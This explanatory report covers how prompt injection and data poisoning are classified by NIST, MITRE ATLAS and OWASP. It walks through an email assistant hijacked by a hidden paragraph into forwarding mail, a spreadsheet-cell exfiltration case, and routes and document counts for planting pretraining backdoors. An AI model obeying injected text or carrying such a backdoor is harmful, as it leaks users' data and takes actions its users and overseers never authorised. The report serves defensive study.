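# How AI security threats such as prompt injection and data poisoning are documented and learned by practitioners

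## What are prompt injection and data poisoning, and why are they hard to record?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. These systems are built around a model, a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. An attacker can therefore tamper with the training data, which is called data poisoning, or give the trained model misleading input. Prompt injection is an attack of the second kind on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

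Practitioners, the people who build, deploy, test or defend machine learning systems at work, can read about both attacks in many places. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the non-profit organisation MITRE classify attack types, and the security foundation OWASP ranks them. Some public databases number individual flaws, and others collect incident reports. Standards bodies and legislators set out what developers should or must do. Most of these formats come from conventional computer security and fit the two attacks poorly because of how the attacks work.

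### Prompt injection

A developer who builds an application on a language model usually starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model. When someone uses the application, it adds their request and any documents the task needs, and the model receives everything as one stretch of text. Prompt injection is text or other input that makes the model follow instructions the developer did not intend. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of the field, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the attack to the step that combines these inputs, because it puts untrusted text in the same prompt as text from a more trusted source.

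In a direct injection the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the application. In an indirect injection the attacker never opens the application, and plants the instructions in something the model will read later, such as a web page, a CV or an email. The user is then often the victim. An email assistant shows how this goes:

1. A company gives its staff an assistant that can search a mailbox and send messages.
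2. An outsider writes to an employee. One paragraph of the message addresses the assistant and requests that certain other messages go to an outside address. The sender may format the paragraph so that the mail program does not display it.
3. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the unread mail.
4. The application fetches the messages and puts them into one text with the system prompt and the employee's request.
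5. The model generates its output from that text. If the injection works, the output contains a command to the mail-sending tool as well as the summary.
6. The application runs the command with the employee's permissions. The employee reads an ordinary summary.

Vassilev and colleagues describe this forwarding attack and a worse variant, in which the message instructs the assistant to send similar messages to everyone in the contact list, so the attack spreads like a computer worm.

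Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the form's contents, so the database can never interpret the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security staff against treating the two attacks as alike. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far, and it has no separate channel for instructions. Developers can mark outside content as data or train the model to give real instructions priority. Both make attacks harder, but neither creates a firm boundary. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and that designers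 should plan for attacks that get through.

It can even be unclear whether a sentence is an injection. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document with a line asking for the completed report to be sent to a certain address. An assistant that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user wanted a summary of the document, but has done its job if the user told it to carry out the document's instructions. Similarly, an email asking for details of a share offering could be a legitimate request or an injection, depending on whether a colleague or a stranger wrote it.

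### Data poisoning

Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data so that the model misbehaves. Early attacks aimed to cause indiscriminate damage, which NIST calls "availability poisoning." Researchers showed, for example, that an attacker could make a spam filter useless by sending spam full of words common in legitimate mail. A filter that learns from those messages starts to block legitimate mail too. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only on a few chosen inputs.

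A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that poisoning plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In an early demonstration from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the attacker's category. Indiscriminate poisoning causes a general collapse in accuracy, which developers already monitor. A backdoor is much harder to detect because the model can pass the same tests as a clean one.

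An attacker who can edit web pages could poison a language model through its pretraining data. Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, and it uses text that automated crawlers collect from the public web. The attacker writes passages that pair an unusual phrase with the behaviour they want, and gets them onto pages that a crawler will visit. Later, a developer downloads the crawled text, removes menus and similar page elements, filters out text that looks poor, and trains a model on the rest. The developer then post-trains the model on selected examples to make it an assistant, and releases it. The assistant behaves normally until a user's prompt, or a document it reads, contains the phrase.

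*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes two of the ways an attacker can get text into training data. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and change what they serve. Wikipedia enters datasets as periodic snapshots, so a malicious edit made just before a snapshot can stay in the dataset even if editors soon remove it from the site.

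Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a cruder method, automated posting in comment sections, and estimated how much of the planted text would reach a training set. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead they took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls, swapped real comments for poisoned ones and ran the pages through standard extraction and filtering tools. Their estimate is a product of three probabilities:

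P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About one attempt in 770 therefore succeeds. The first factor is probably too high, because it counts every page with a detected comment section as one the attacker can write on. Even so, the low success rate is not much of an obstacle to an attacker who can automate attempts with a script. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route because the crawler does not extract their text.

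### How many documents it takes

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, often 0.1%, which is a lot of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the percentage matters. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

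The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The standard training set had about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of data, and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

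The simple backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document opened with genuine text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team compared the model's output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They treated a rise of 50 as a sign that the attack worked. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200.

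The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. They made up 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model, more than 20 times the share, but the attack worked no better. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of the training tokens, as previously assumed, poisoning the largest model would have taken roughly 155,000 documents of that length. These results suggest that a bigger training set does not weaken the attack, and it gives the attacker more places to insert poisoned documents.

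The figure of 250, however, comes from tests of a backdoor that produces gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In smaller experiments the team also made a model switch from English to German, and used poisoned fine-tuning data (the smaller datasets of later training) to make models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but these tests did not establish 250 as a universal figure. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting a text into the training set, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make the page longer. At the inclusion rate estimated by Graf and colleagues, getting 250 documents into the training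 set would take about 190,000 attempted posts.

The study also did not include post-training, so it did not show whether a backdoor would survive into a finished product. Later results are mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, took models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters through a complete training pipeline. They found that a backdoor from pretraining could survive clean post-training and make an AI agent (a language model connected to tools with which it can act) take harmful actions, and that the effect grew with model size. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they used poison to bias models towards one of two competing companies. After post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model ten times larger kept under 15%. The results may differ because one study trained models to take a triggered action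 and the other to hold a general preference, but nobody has yet compared the two directly at the scale of a commercial model.

### Why ordinary security records fit badly

When a researcher finds a flaw in ordinary software, the result is usually a short public notice listing the product, the affected versions, the defect and the update to install. This works because the defect is in a specific part of the code and the update removes it. Prompt injection often involves no faulty line of code to correct. A developer can block a known attack phrase, but as David C notes, there are endless ways to reword it. A backdoor is no easier to patch, because it lies somewhere in billions of parameters. Training the model again from clean data would remove it, but only if the developer knows which data are clean.

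Prompt injection is also hard to record because an attack's outcome can vary by chance. A SQL injection that works once will work again if the software hasn't changed, whereas language models usually pick each token at random from a set of likely candidates, so the same malicious email may succeed once and fail the next five times. Whoever writes the record has to choose what counts as success. Hu and colleagues count a test prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts works, because they expect an agent in real use to meet the trigger many times. That is reasonable, but a tester who allowed a single attempt could report a much lower figure for the same model. Success rates also depend on the test set. Chang and colleagues examined nine collections of prompt injection tests and found that most cover only a small part of the range of possible attacks, so a low success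 rate on one collection is weak evidence of a low rate on the others. A model update can change all of these rates.

The flaw is also hard to locate. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, treats an AI system as an information system in which the model is one component, alongside training data, outside sources of knowledge and connected software. In the email example, one could blame the model for acting on a stranger's paragraph, or the application for leaving the send tool switched on while the model reads mail from strangers. David C favours a design rule that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. The rule would stop the theft, but the model would be just as likely to follow injected instructions. If the model and the application come from different companies, each can plausibly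 tell a researcher to report the problem to the other. Some assistants also keep a memory between sessions, so an injected instruction can reappear as apparently trusted guidance long after the original email has gone.

Data poisoning involves an even longer chain of responsibility. Vassilev and colleagues observe that usually no single organisation controls all the data used to train a large model, and that few developers publish details of their sources. An outsider who suspects poisoning may therefore be unable to find out whether the suspicious page was in the training set.

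Poisoning may also go unsuspected. Months can pass between the day an attacker plants a text and the day a model trained on it reaches users, and a backdoor then has no visible effect until someone supplies the trigger. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary capability tests did not reveal their backdoor. Searching the data is not much more promising, because a few hundred documents are very hard to find in a large pretraining corpus. The real cases of poisoning in the NIST taxonomy were more visible. Users corrupted Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down at once. The other cases involve Google's Gmail spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software. All three systems kept learning from new input after release, so the attackers could see their target and the owners could see the results. None of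 these cases involved a language model poisoned in pretraining. The absence of records could mean that such attacks are rare or that they have gone undetected.

### What there is to record

Security people use several words for the things they write down, and the differences matter more here than usual. An attack type is a method, described without reference to any particular product. A weakness is a general type of flaw that can occur in many products. A vulnerability is a specific exploitable flaw in a specific product, and an incident is an event in which a system was in fact attacked or caused harm. Applied to the two examples:

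| | Email assistant | Model trained on edited web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Attack type | Indirect prompt injection | Backdoor poisoning |
| Weakness | Strangers' text can steer a tool that has the user's permissions | The developer trains on text without checking its origin or integrity |
| Vulnerability | One company's assistant, in a certain version, forwards mail after reading a crafted message | A certain released model misbehaves when it meets a certain trigger |
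| Incident | An outsider obtains an employee's mail in this way | Somebody uses the trigger against a business that runs the model |

A vulnerability, an incident or an attack type can be recorded without a record of the other two. A researcher who breaks the assistant in a laboratory and reports it has found a vulnerability, but it may never lead to an incident. Tay was an incident, but its defect is hard to name because the chatbot learned from its users, as Microsoft had designed it to. The 250-document experiment is evidence about an attack type, not about any product on the market.

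People in the field use these terms more loosely than the table does. David C calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability, where a stricter writer would call it an attack type. The NIST glossary defines prompt injection, data poisoning and dozens of other terms, but not weakness, vulnerability or incident. The number of attack types also varies by source. Kiribuchi and colleagues sort attacks by technical method and count eleven, while NIST also sorts by the attacker's goal and so lists some methods more than once.

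Documenting an attack does not oblige anyone to defend against it. A catalogue, which is a public list or knowledge base of attack types, may include advice, but following it is voluntary. The NIST taxonomy likewise carries a notice that it has no force of law. A technical standard sets out requirements that the members of a standards body have agreed on, but a company may ignore it unless a contract or a law makes it binding. A law binds everyone within its scope. For the email assistant, a catalogue would describe the attack, a standard might require the developer to restrict the send tool, and a law might make the company responsible for the stolen mail.

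## How do NIST and MITRE classify attacks on AI systems?

NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker wants and what they need to get it. MITRE's knowledge base, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), instead organizes the methods an attacker might use by the step of the attack.

### NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues based the NIST taxonomy on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. The current edition, from March 2025, is a long prose document with an index of numbered attack types. Vassilev and colleagues don't claim that it covers everything, and point out that the literature grew by more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

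They divide the field first by type of system. Predictive AI gives its input a label or a number, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces new text, images or other content. They then describe an attack along four dimensions:

- the stage of the system's life cycle at which it happens, chiefly training or deployment;
- the attacker's goal;
- the attacker's capabilities, meaning the parts of the system they can change or use;
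- the attacker's knowledge of the system, which ranges from "white-box" (everything) through "gray-box" to "black-box" (little or nothing).

Three of the goals come from ordinary computer security. An attack on availability stops people from using the system, an attack on integrity makes it produce the results the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy extracts information. "Privacy" here also covers a company's secrets, such as a model's parameters. Generative systems have a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker gets around the developer's limits on the model.

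NIST's taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities for predictive systems. An attacker may be able to alter the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives after release, or may only be able to send it queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. NIST calls poisoning under this restriction "clean-label", and someone checking the labels by hand would find nothing wrong with them.

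Poisoning happens during training, prompt injection happens during deployment, and backdoor attacks involve both stages. Writing about predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and later inputs, since the attacker has to plant the trigger and then present it. With a language model, the attacker may not need to present the trigger, because an innocent user could type the phrase by chance.

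The index for generative AI lists the two running examples under these goals (each number has the prefix NISTAML):

| Attacker's goal | Poisoning of data | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data poisoning (.013) | Direct (.018), indirect (.015) |
| Integrity | Data poisoning (.013), backdoor (.023), targeted (.024) | Direct (.018), indirect (.015) |
| Privacy | Backdoor (.023) | Direct (.018), indirect (.015) |
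| Misuse | None | Direct (.018) |

The index lists .018 as "Prompt Injection", but the chapters cover indirect injection separately. Only direct injection appears under misuse, presumably because the person trying to get around a model's limits is usually its user.

As the table shows, one attack can appear in several places. Kiribuchi and colleagues think this makes the taxonomy hard to use. They point out that model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the parameters directly, is listed under three numbers, and that "Indirect Prompt Injection" and "Misaligned Outputs" describe the same attack from two perspectives. Their own scheme groups six NIST entries under prompt injection and five under data poisoning.

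I would not call the repetition a plain mistake, though.

 

A reader worried mainly about leaks of customer data can look under privacy and find every relevant attack without knowing its name. But the repetition makes it harder to count attack types or cite them by number. The text discusses data poisoning of generative models in its chapter on supply-chain attacks, but the index lists only model poisoning under that heading. In June 2025, NIST also posted a notice of an error on page x of the report by Vassilev and colleagues, where the index begins.

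### How ATLAS is organised

MITRE started ATLAS in 2020 with Microsoft and other contributors, under the name Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training company. Its structure comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks, which many security staff already know. ATLAS has five kinds of record:

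- A tactic is something the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as Initial Access or Exfiltration (getting stolen data out).
- A technique is a method of achieving it.
- A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique.
- A mitigation is a defence that may help against certain techniques.
- A case study is an account of one attack, in steps, with a technique for each step.

Fourteen of the 16 current tactics in MITRE ATLAS come from ATT&CK, and MITRE wrote the other two for ATLAS. AI Model Access covers ways of accessing a model, from sending it queries to holding a copy of its parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as embedding a backdoor or training a substitute model to practise on.

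The borrowed tactics give ATLAS a wider scope than the NIST taxonomy, in which Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional security taxonomies. ATLAS includes these attacks because someone who wants to tamper with a company's training data may well begin by stealing an engineer's password.

### Two entries

Prompt injection is technique AML.T0051. MITRE reproduces the wording in D3FEND, its companion knowledge base of defences, and PromptRiskDB, an independent site that republishes ATLAS data, shows several other fields. The entry contains:

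- An identifier and a name. The name is "LLM Prompt Injection". Sub-techniques add three digits to the identifier, so direct injection is AML.T0051.000 and indirect injection is AML.T0051.001.
- A description. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection* gives the usual definition and adds that the effects can last for a whole session.
- A tactic, which is Execution (running the attacker's commands).
- A maturity level, which is "realized". MITRE uses this field to grade the evidence that attackers can use or have used the technique.
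- Mitigations. One of them is AI Telemetry Logging, which means keeping records of what the system does. Logs help the owner to notice or reconstruct an attack, but don't block it.

MITRE D3FEND's first two sub-techniques, Direct and Indirect, follow the familiar division of injection attacks. A third, Triggered, covers injections that a user's action or a system event sets off.

A single tactic barely covers all this. The description mentions using prompt injection to gain initial access and to bypass defences, and both correspond to other tactics in the matrix. The D3FEND page also shows that much more work has gone into naming the attack than into countering it. D3FEND links attacks to defences through the digital objects they touch, and nobody has yet defined any such objects for prompt injection.

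Poisoning of training data doesn't have one main entry with neat subdivisions. The closest is AML.T0020, Poison Training Data. Its identifier and name are as plain as those for prompt injection, but the tactic depends on the purpose the poison serves. CyberDefenders gives a poisoned dataset as an example of Persistence, which means keeping a foothold, and puts embedding a backdoor under AI Attack Staging. Kiribuchi and colleagues, working from ATLAS as it stood in mid-2025, matched data poisoning to five entries. Besides AML.T0020 these were:

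- AML.T0010.002, the compromise of data in the supply chain;
- AML.T0018.000, poisoning a model to give it a backdoor;
- AML.T0031, eroding a model's integrity;
- AML.T0059, eroding a dataset's integrity.

These entries overlap, so a team searching ATLAS for its poisoning risk has to read all five. For example, an attacker who edits web pages to plant a backdoor in a future language model has arguably used the first two as well as AML.T0020.

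The word "poisoning" also has a looser meaning in ATLAS than in the NIST taxonomy, where data poisoning always involves training data. AML.T0099, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, covers placing malicious content where an agent will read it while working. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents and contributed to this part of ATLAS, says the technique can include prompt injection. Another entry, AML.T0070, covers poisoning the documents that a model looks up to answer questions, and Kiribuchi and colleagues classify it as prompt injection. A report that an assistant has suffered "poisoning" could therefore mean that its training data are corrupt or only that it read a malicious file while working. Retraining might help only in the first case.

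### The data file and the levels of evidence

MITRE also publishes ATLAS as a single file, ATLAS.yaml, in a public code repository. YAML is a plain-text format of labelled fields that both people and programs can read. According to a copy of the project's instructions at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the file starts with an identifier, a name and a version number. The matrix follows, with its lists of tactics, techniques and mitigations, and then a list of case studies. The repository list in MITRE's *ATLAS* also includes versions in STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats. A company can load these files into its own software and, for example, tag an alert with AML.T0051.

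The ATLAS file lists techniques and sub-techniques together. The May 2026 release has about 170 entries in total, of which about 101 are main techniques. People cite both figures as the number of "techniques" in ATLAS.

The maturity field arrived with version 5.0.0 in September 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
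- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised attack on a system to find its flaws) or in a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

By these definitions, the 250-document poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues is evidence for "feasible", and the corruption of Microsoft's Tay chatbot through its conversations is evidence for "realized". Both attacks are called poisoning but have little else in common, so a single rating for a broad entry can hide large differences between the attacks it covers.

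For example, PromptRiskDB lists the parent entry for prompt injection as "realized", but PromptRiskDB's *Indirect* lists the indirect sub-technique only as "demonstrated". A reader who stops at the parent entry might conclude that ATLAS has evidence of criminals using the email attack, when the rating for indirect injection rests on tests and demonstrations. The levels also don't measure how often an attack succeeds or how much damage it does, so a technique used once, ineptly, is rated higher ("realized") than one that works every time in a laboratory ("feasible").

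### How a finding becomes an entry

Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation or case study through the ATLAS website. The site checks each uploaded case study file against a schema, a formal description of the fields the file must contain. This check catches missing or misplaced fields, but people have to judge whether the attack happened as described. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) publicly describes the process but gives no criteria for accepting a proposal.

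One entry began with SesameOp, malicious software that used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, to pass commands between the attacker and an infected computer. The traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI service. Zenity turned the published research on SesameOp into a case study (AML.CS0042), which then inspired a general technique, AI Service API (AML.T0096). The attacker used the AI service as a relay and didn't have to trick a model, so the case would probably fall outside the NIST taxonomy, which covers attacks that exploit the way machine learning works.

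Zenity also worked with MITRE on the September 2025 release, which added 15 techniques and sub-techniques. Of these, 11 have "agent" in their names. The company knows the subject well, but it also has a commercial interest in how ATLAS describes that subject. Zenity tells readers that buyers increasingly ask whether a security product's detections map to ATLAS techniques, and a vendor that helps write the entries can more easily say yes. That interest may help to explain why ATLAS gains entries on some subjects faster than on others, though it doesn't make the entries wrong.

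A larger group contributes to ATLAS through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter name 16 participating organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens and five banks. They credit the project with helping develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations. It also added a filter that lets readers sort the matrix by maturity, and a faster procedure for writing up major incidents. ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, while NIST has not published a new edition of its taxonomy since March 2025.

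The published counts show this growth. The launch counts come from MITRE (2021) and the September 2025 counts from MITRE ATLAS. The November counts come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, and the May 2026 counts from CyberDefenders.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
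| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 57 |

Between September 2025 and May 2026, the number of techniques rose by about half and the number of case studies by nearly three-quarters. Over the same period, MITRE made submission easier, released updates more often and had help from a large group of companies. Any of these would raise the counts even if attackers had done nothing new, so the increases don't measure how fast attacks are growing.

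### The email attack under both schemes

In the email assistant example, an outsider's message makes the assistant forward an employee's mail. NIST would classify this as a privacy attack on a deployed generative system. The attack is close to black-box, because the attacker needs to know little more than that the company uses such an assistant. Its main identifier is NISTAML.015, Indirect Prompt Injection. NISTAML.039, Compromising Connected Resources, also seems to fit, because the harm comes through the mailbox connected to the model.

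ATLAS breaks the same attack into steps. Going by the names of the techniques, a reasonable mapping would be:

| What happens | ATLAS technique | What a defender could look for |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the outsider's paragraph and follows it | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Instructions inside incoming mail |
| The assistant collects other messages from the mailbox | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Searches the employee did not ask for |
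| The assistant sends them to an outside address | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Outgoing mail to an unfamiliar recipient |

The NIST version is more useful to someone designing the assistant because it shows how little the attacker needs. For someone monitoring the assistant in operation, the ATLAS version is a better fit, since it identifies three points where the theft could be noticed. If the message also told the assistant to forward all future mail, the ATLAS mapping would include another step, AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory.

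Neither classification captures what the employee had asked for, what permissions the assistant had or how often the attack works. The task matters a good deal, as Chang and colleagues argue. Their 2026 classification of indirect prompt injection has nine dimensions with two options each, and they included a dimension only if it affects which defences work. They ask:

- whether the system trusts the source of the text;
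- whether the attack arrives in one piece or several;
- whether the user can see it;
- whether a person could understand it without decoding;
- whether it waits for some condition;
- whether it changes the agent's memory or settings;
- whether it concerns the same topic as the user's task;
- whether it changes the agent's choice of actions or only their content;
- whether it leaves the user's task intact.

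The email attack comes from an untrusted source, in one piece that is hidden but readable. It has no condition and does not change memory. It adds an action and leaves the requested summary intact. Its topic is harder to classify, because forwarding other people's messages is unrelated to summarising unread mail, but both are mailbox tasks. Two careful people might label it differently.

The extra detail is useful because two attacks that ATLAS would both call indirect prompt injection can need different defences. Suppose the hidden paragraph instead told the assistant to report a $500 invoice as $50. Limiting which tools the assistant may use would stop the forwarding but not the false total, because the assistant is supposed to write summaries.

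One of the six published cases in the study shows this in a real product. A malicious instruction in a spreadsheet cell made a model encode other customers' data in its answer as a control sequence for the Mac's Terminal program. Terminal interpreted the sequence and sent the data out in a network request. The model called no tools, so a defence that monitored only tool calls would have missed the attack.

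To classify an attack this precisely, a person has to know the user's task and the system's settings, which a short public report may not include. The scheme also leaves out direct injection. It is probably better suited to planning tests than to classifying incidents. Chang and colleagues used it to show that nine test collections combined still left 13% of the possible pairings of categories untested.

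### What the catalogues leave out

Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their eleven attack types with both schemes in 2025. They found two types that NIST lacked, code injection and adversarial fine-tuning. Code injection hides a malicious program in a model file or similar component, and adversarial fine-tuning gives a finished model further training to make it misbehave. ATLAS had code injection but lacked adversarial fine-tuning. It also lacked:

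- attribute inference, which means deducing a sensitive fact about someone in the training data;
- property inference, which means deducing general features of the training data;
- prompt stealing, which means working out the prompt behind a model's output;
- Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing the cells nearby.

Some of these gaps follow from the scope each organisation chose. Code injection resembles conventional software attacks, which NIST says it leaves to other taxonomies. The comparison also predates the September 2025 release of ATLAS and MITRE's later additions, so it can't show what is missing today. Both schemes already included prompt injection and data poisoning.

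Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, looked for gaps on a larger scale. They collected 93 threats, 26 from ATLAS incidents, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports of harm from AI) and 55 from peer-reviewed papers. They used a system built on one of OpenAI's language models to extract the attack methods from more than 300 articles. They report several threats that ATLAS does not cover, including model theft through commercial APIs, leakage of memorised training data, and a way to break a model's safeguards by repeatedly asking it which of two answers it prefers.

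The earlier comparison makes these look less like gaps. Kiribuchi and colleagues had already found ATLAS entries for model extraction, data leakage from language models and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), so what Foundjem and colleagues found missing may be particular versions of those attacks. Whether those versions count as gaps depends on how finely a catalogue should divide attacks, and there's no agreed answer. The labels used by Foundjem and colleagues also need checking by hand. Their paper gives GPT-2 as an example of a convolutional neural network, a type of model used mostly for images, but it is a language model with a different design.

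A defender of ATLAS could reply that it was never meant to hold every attack in the literature. Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS™* reproduces a recent description of ATLAS as based on attacks observed in the real world and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. This limit makes sense because security teams have limited time, and a list of everything that has ever worked in a laboratory would make it harder to find the attacks they are likely to meet.

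This reply is only partly convincing, however. An older description in MITRE's *ATLAS* also included what academic research shows to be possible, and the "feasible" level still allows attacks known only from research. An attack with good published evidence could therefore qualify, and its absence may just mean that nobody has submitted it or that MITRE has had other priorities.

Relying on documented attacks also favours those that people notice. A stolen mailbox may leave a trail of sent messages, but a pretraining backdoor can't be rated "realized" until somebody catches one in use, however common such backdoors are.

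## How does OWASP decide which threats matter most?

OWASP decides mainly by a vote among hundreds of practitioners. They rank the security risks of software built on large language models (LLMs) for its Top 10 for LLM Applications. In 2026 the organisers also gave some weight to records of past failures. The voters put prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on the records alone.

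### What the list contains

The LLM list is modelled on OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications. Its three editions are 2023–24, 2025 (dated November 2024) and 2026, which OWASP (2026) posted on 3 August. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, each entry describes a risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends mitigations.

The entry on Excessive Agency, for example, covers damaging actions that result from a model's unexpected or manipulated output. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP blames excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, and advises developers to give the model fewer tools and limit what each one can do. For the email assistant, that could mean removing the tool that sends mail. An appendix maps all ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS.

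Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a security vendor, gives the places in both editions:

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intention |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Leaks of personal, confidential or proprietary data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive Agency | Models with more tools, permissions or autonomy than they need |
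| 4 | 3 | Supply Chain | Compromised models, training data or other components from outside |
| 5 | 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Tampering with training data or with the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Requests that exhaust resources or run up costs |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong or misleading output that people or programs act on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden Context Exposure | Leaks of the system prompt and other text that users should not see |
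| 9 | 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the search systems that fetch documents for a model |
| 10 | 5 | Improper Output Handling | Passing a model's output to other software without adequate checks |

An entry's number can change between editions. LLM04 meant data and model poisoning in the 2025 edition and now means supply chain, so a citation without the year is ambiguous. The changeover added to the confusion, as Eric (2026) found in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that OWASP's landing page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August.

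### What moved, and why

OWASP did not add or remove any categories, but it renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure and broadened it. Three entries rose and five fell. Data and Model Poisoning fell from fourth place in 2025 to fifth only because Excessive Agency moved above it, so the change is not evidence that poisoning has become less of a threat.

The entry for data poisoning also covers only part of the subject. Tampered training data can come under Supply Chain as well, and an SC Media article produced with OWASP lists poisoned search results under Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. A single entry for all of these might have ranked higher.

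Improper Output Handling fell furthest in the ranking. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the risks above it had become more urgent and that output handling had not become any safer. He may be right, but a ranking can't show this, since an entry can fall either because its own risk shrank or because others grew.

Excessive Agency rose in the ranking because many applications are now agents that can edit files or send messages, whereas the typical product used to be a chatbot. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that agents were a source of damage according to both voters and incident records. Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the new rank and argued to ReversingLabs that restricting an agent also restricts its ability to find and repair its own security flaws. His argument is about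 the remedy and does little to show that agents with broad permissions cause less damage than the voters think.

OWASP also has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published on 9 December 2025. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* says this list covers autonomous behaviour, with risks such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning. The LLM list covers models used as one component of an application. The project leads say the risk belongs on the agentic list once a model has tools to call, memory between sessions and effects on other systems.

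The email assistant's risks fall under both lists. Because it has a tool for sending mail, its risks should belong on the agentic list, but Excessive Agency, which ranks third on the LLM list, also covers such tools. OWASP cross-references the lists and tells readers that neither is complete alone, so a developer of the assistant would need both.

### How the vote and the records combine

The project relied on practitioners' judgement for the earlier editions. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the project began and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to influence the decision.

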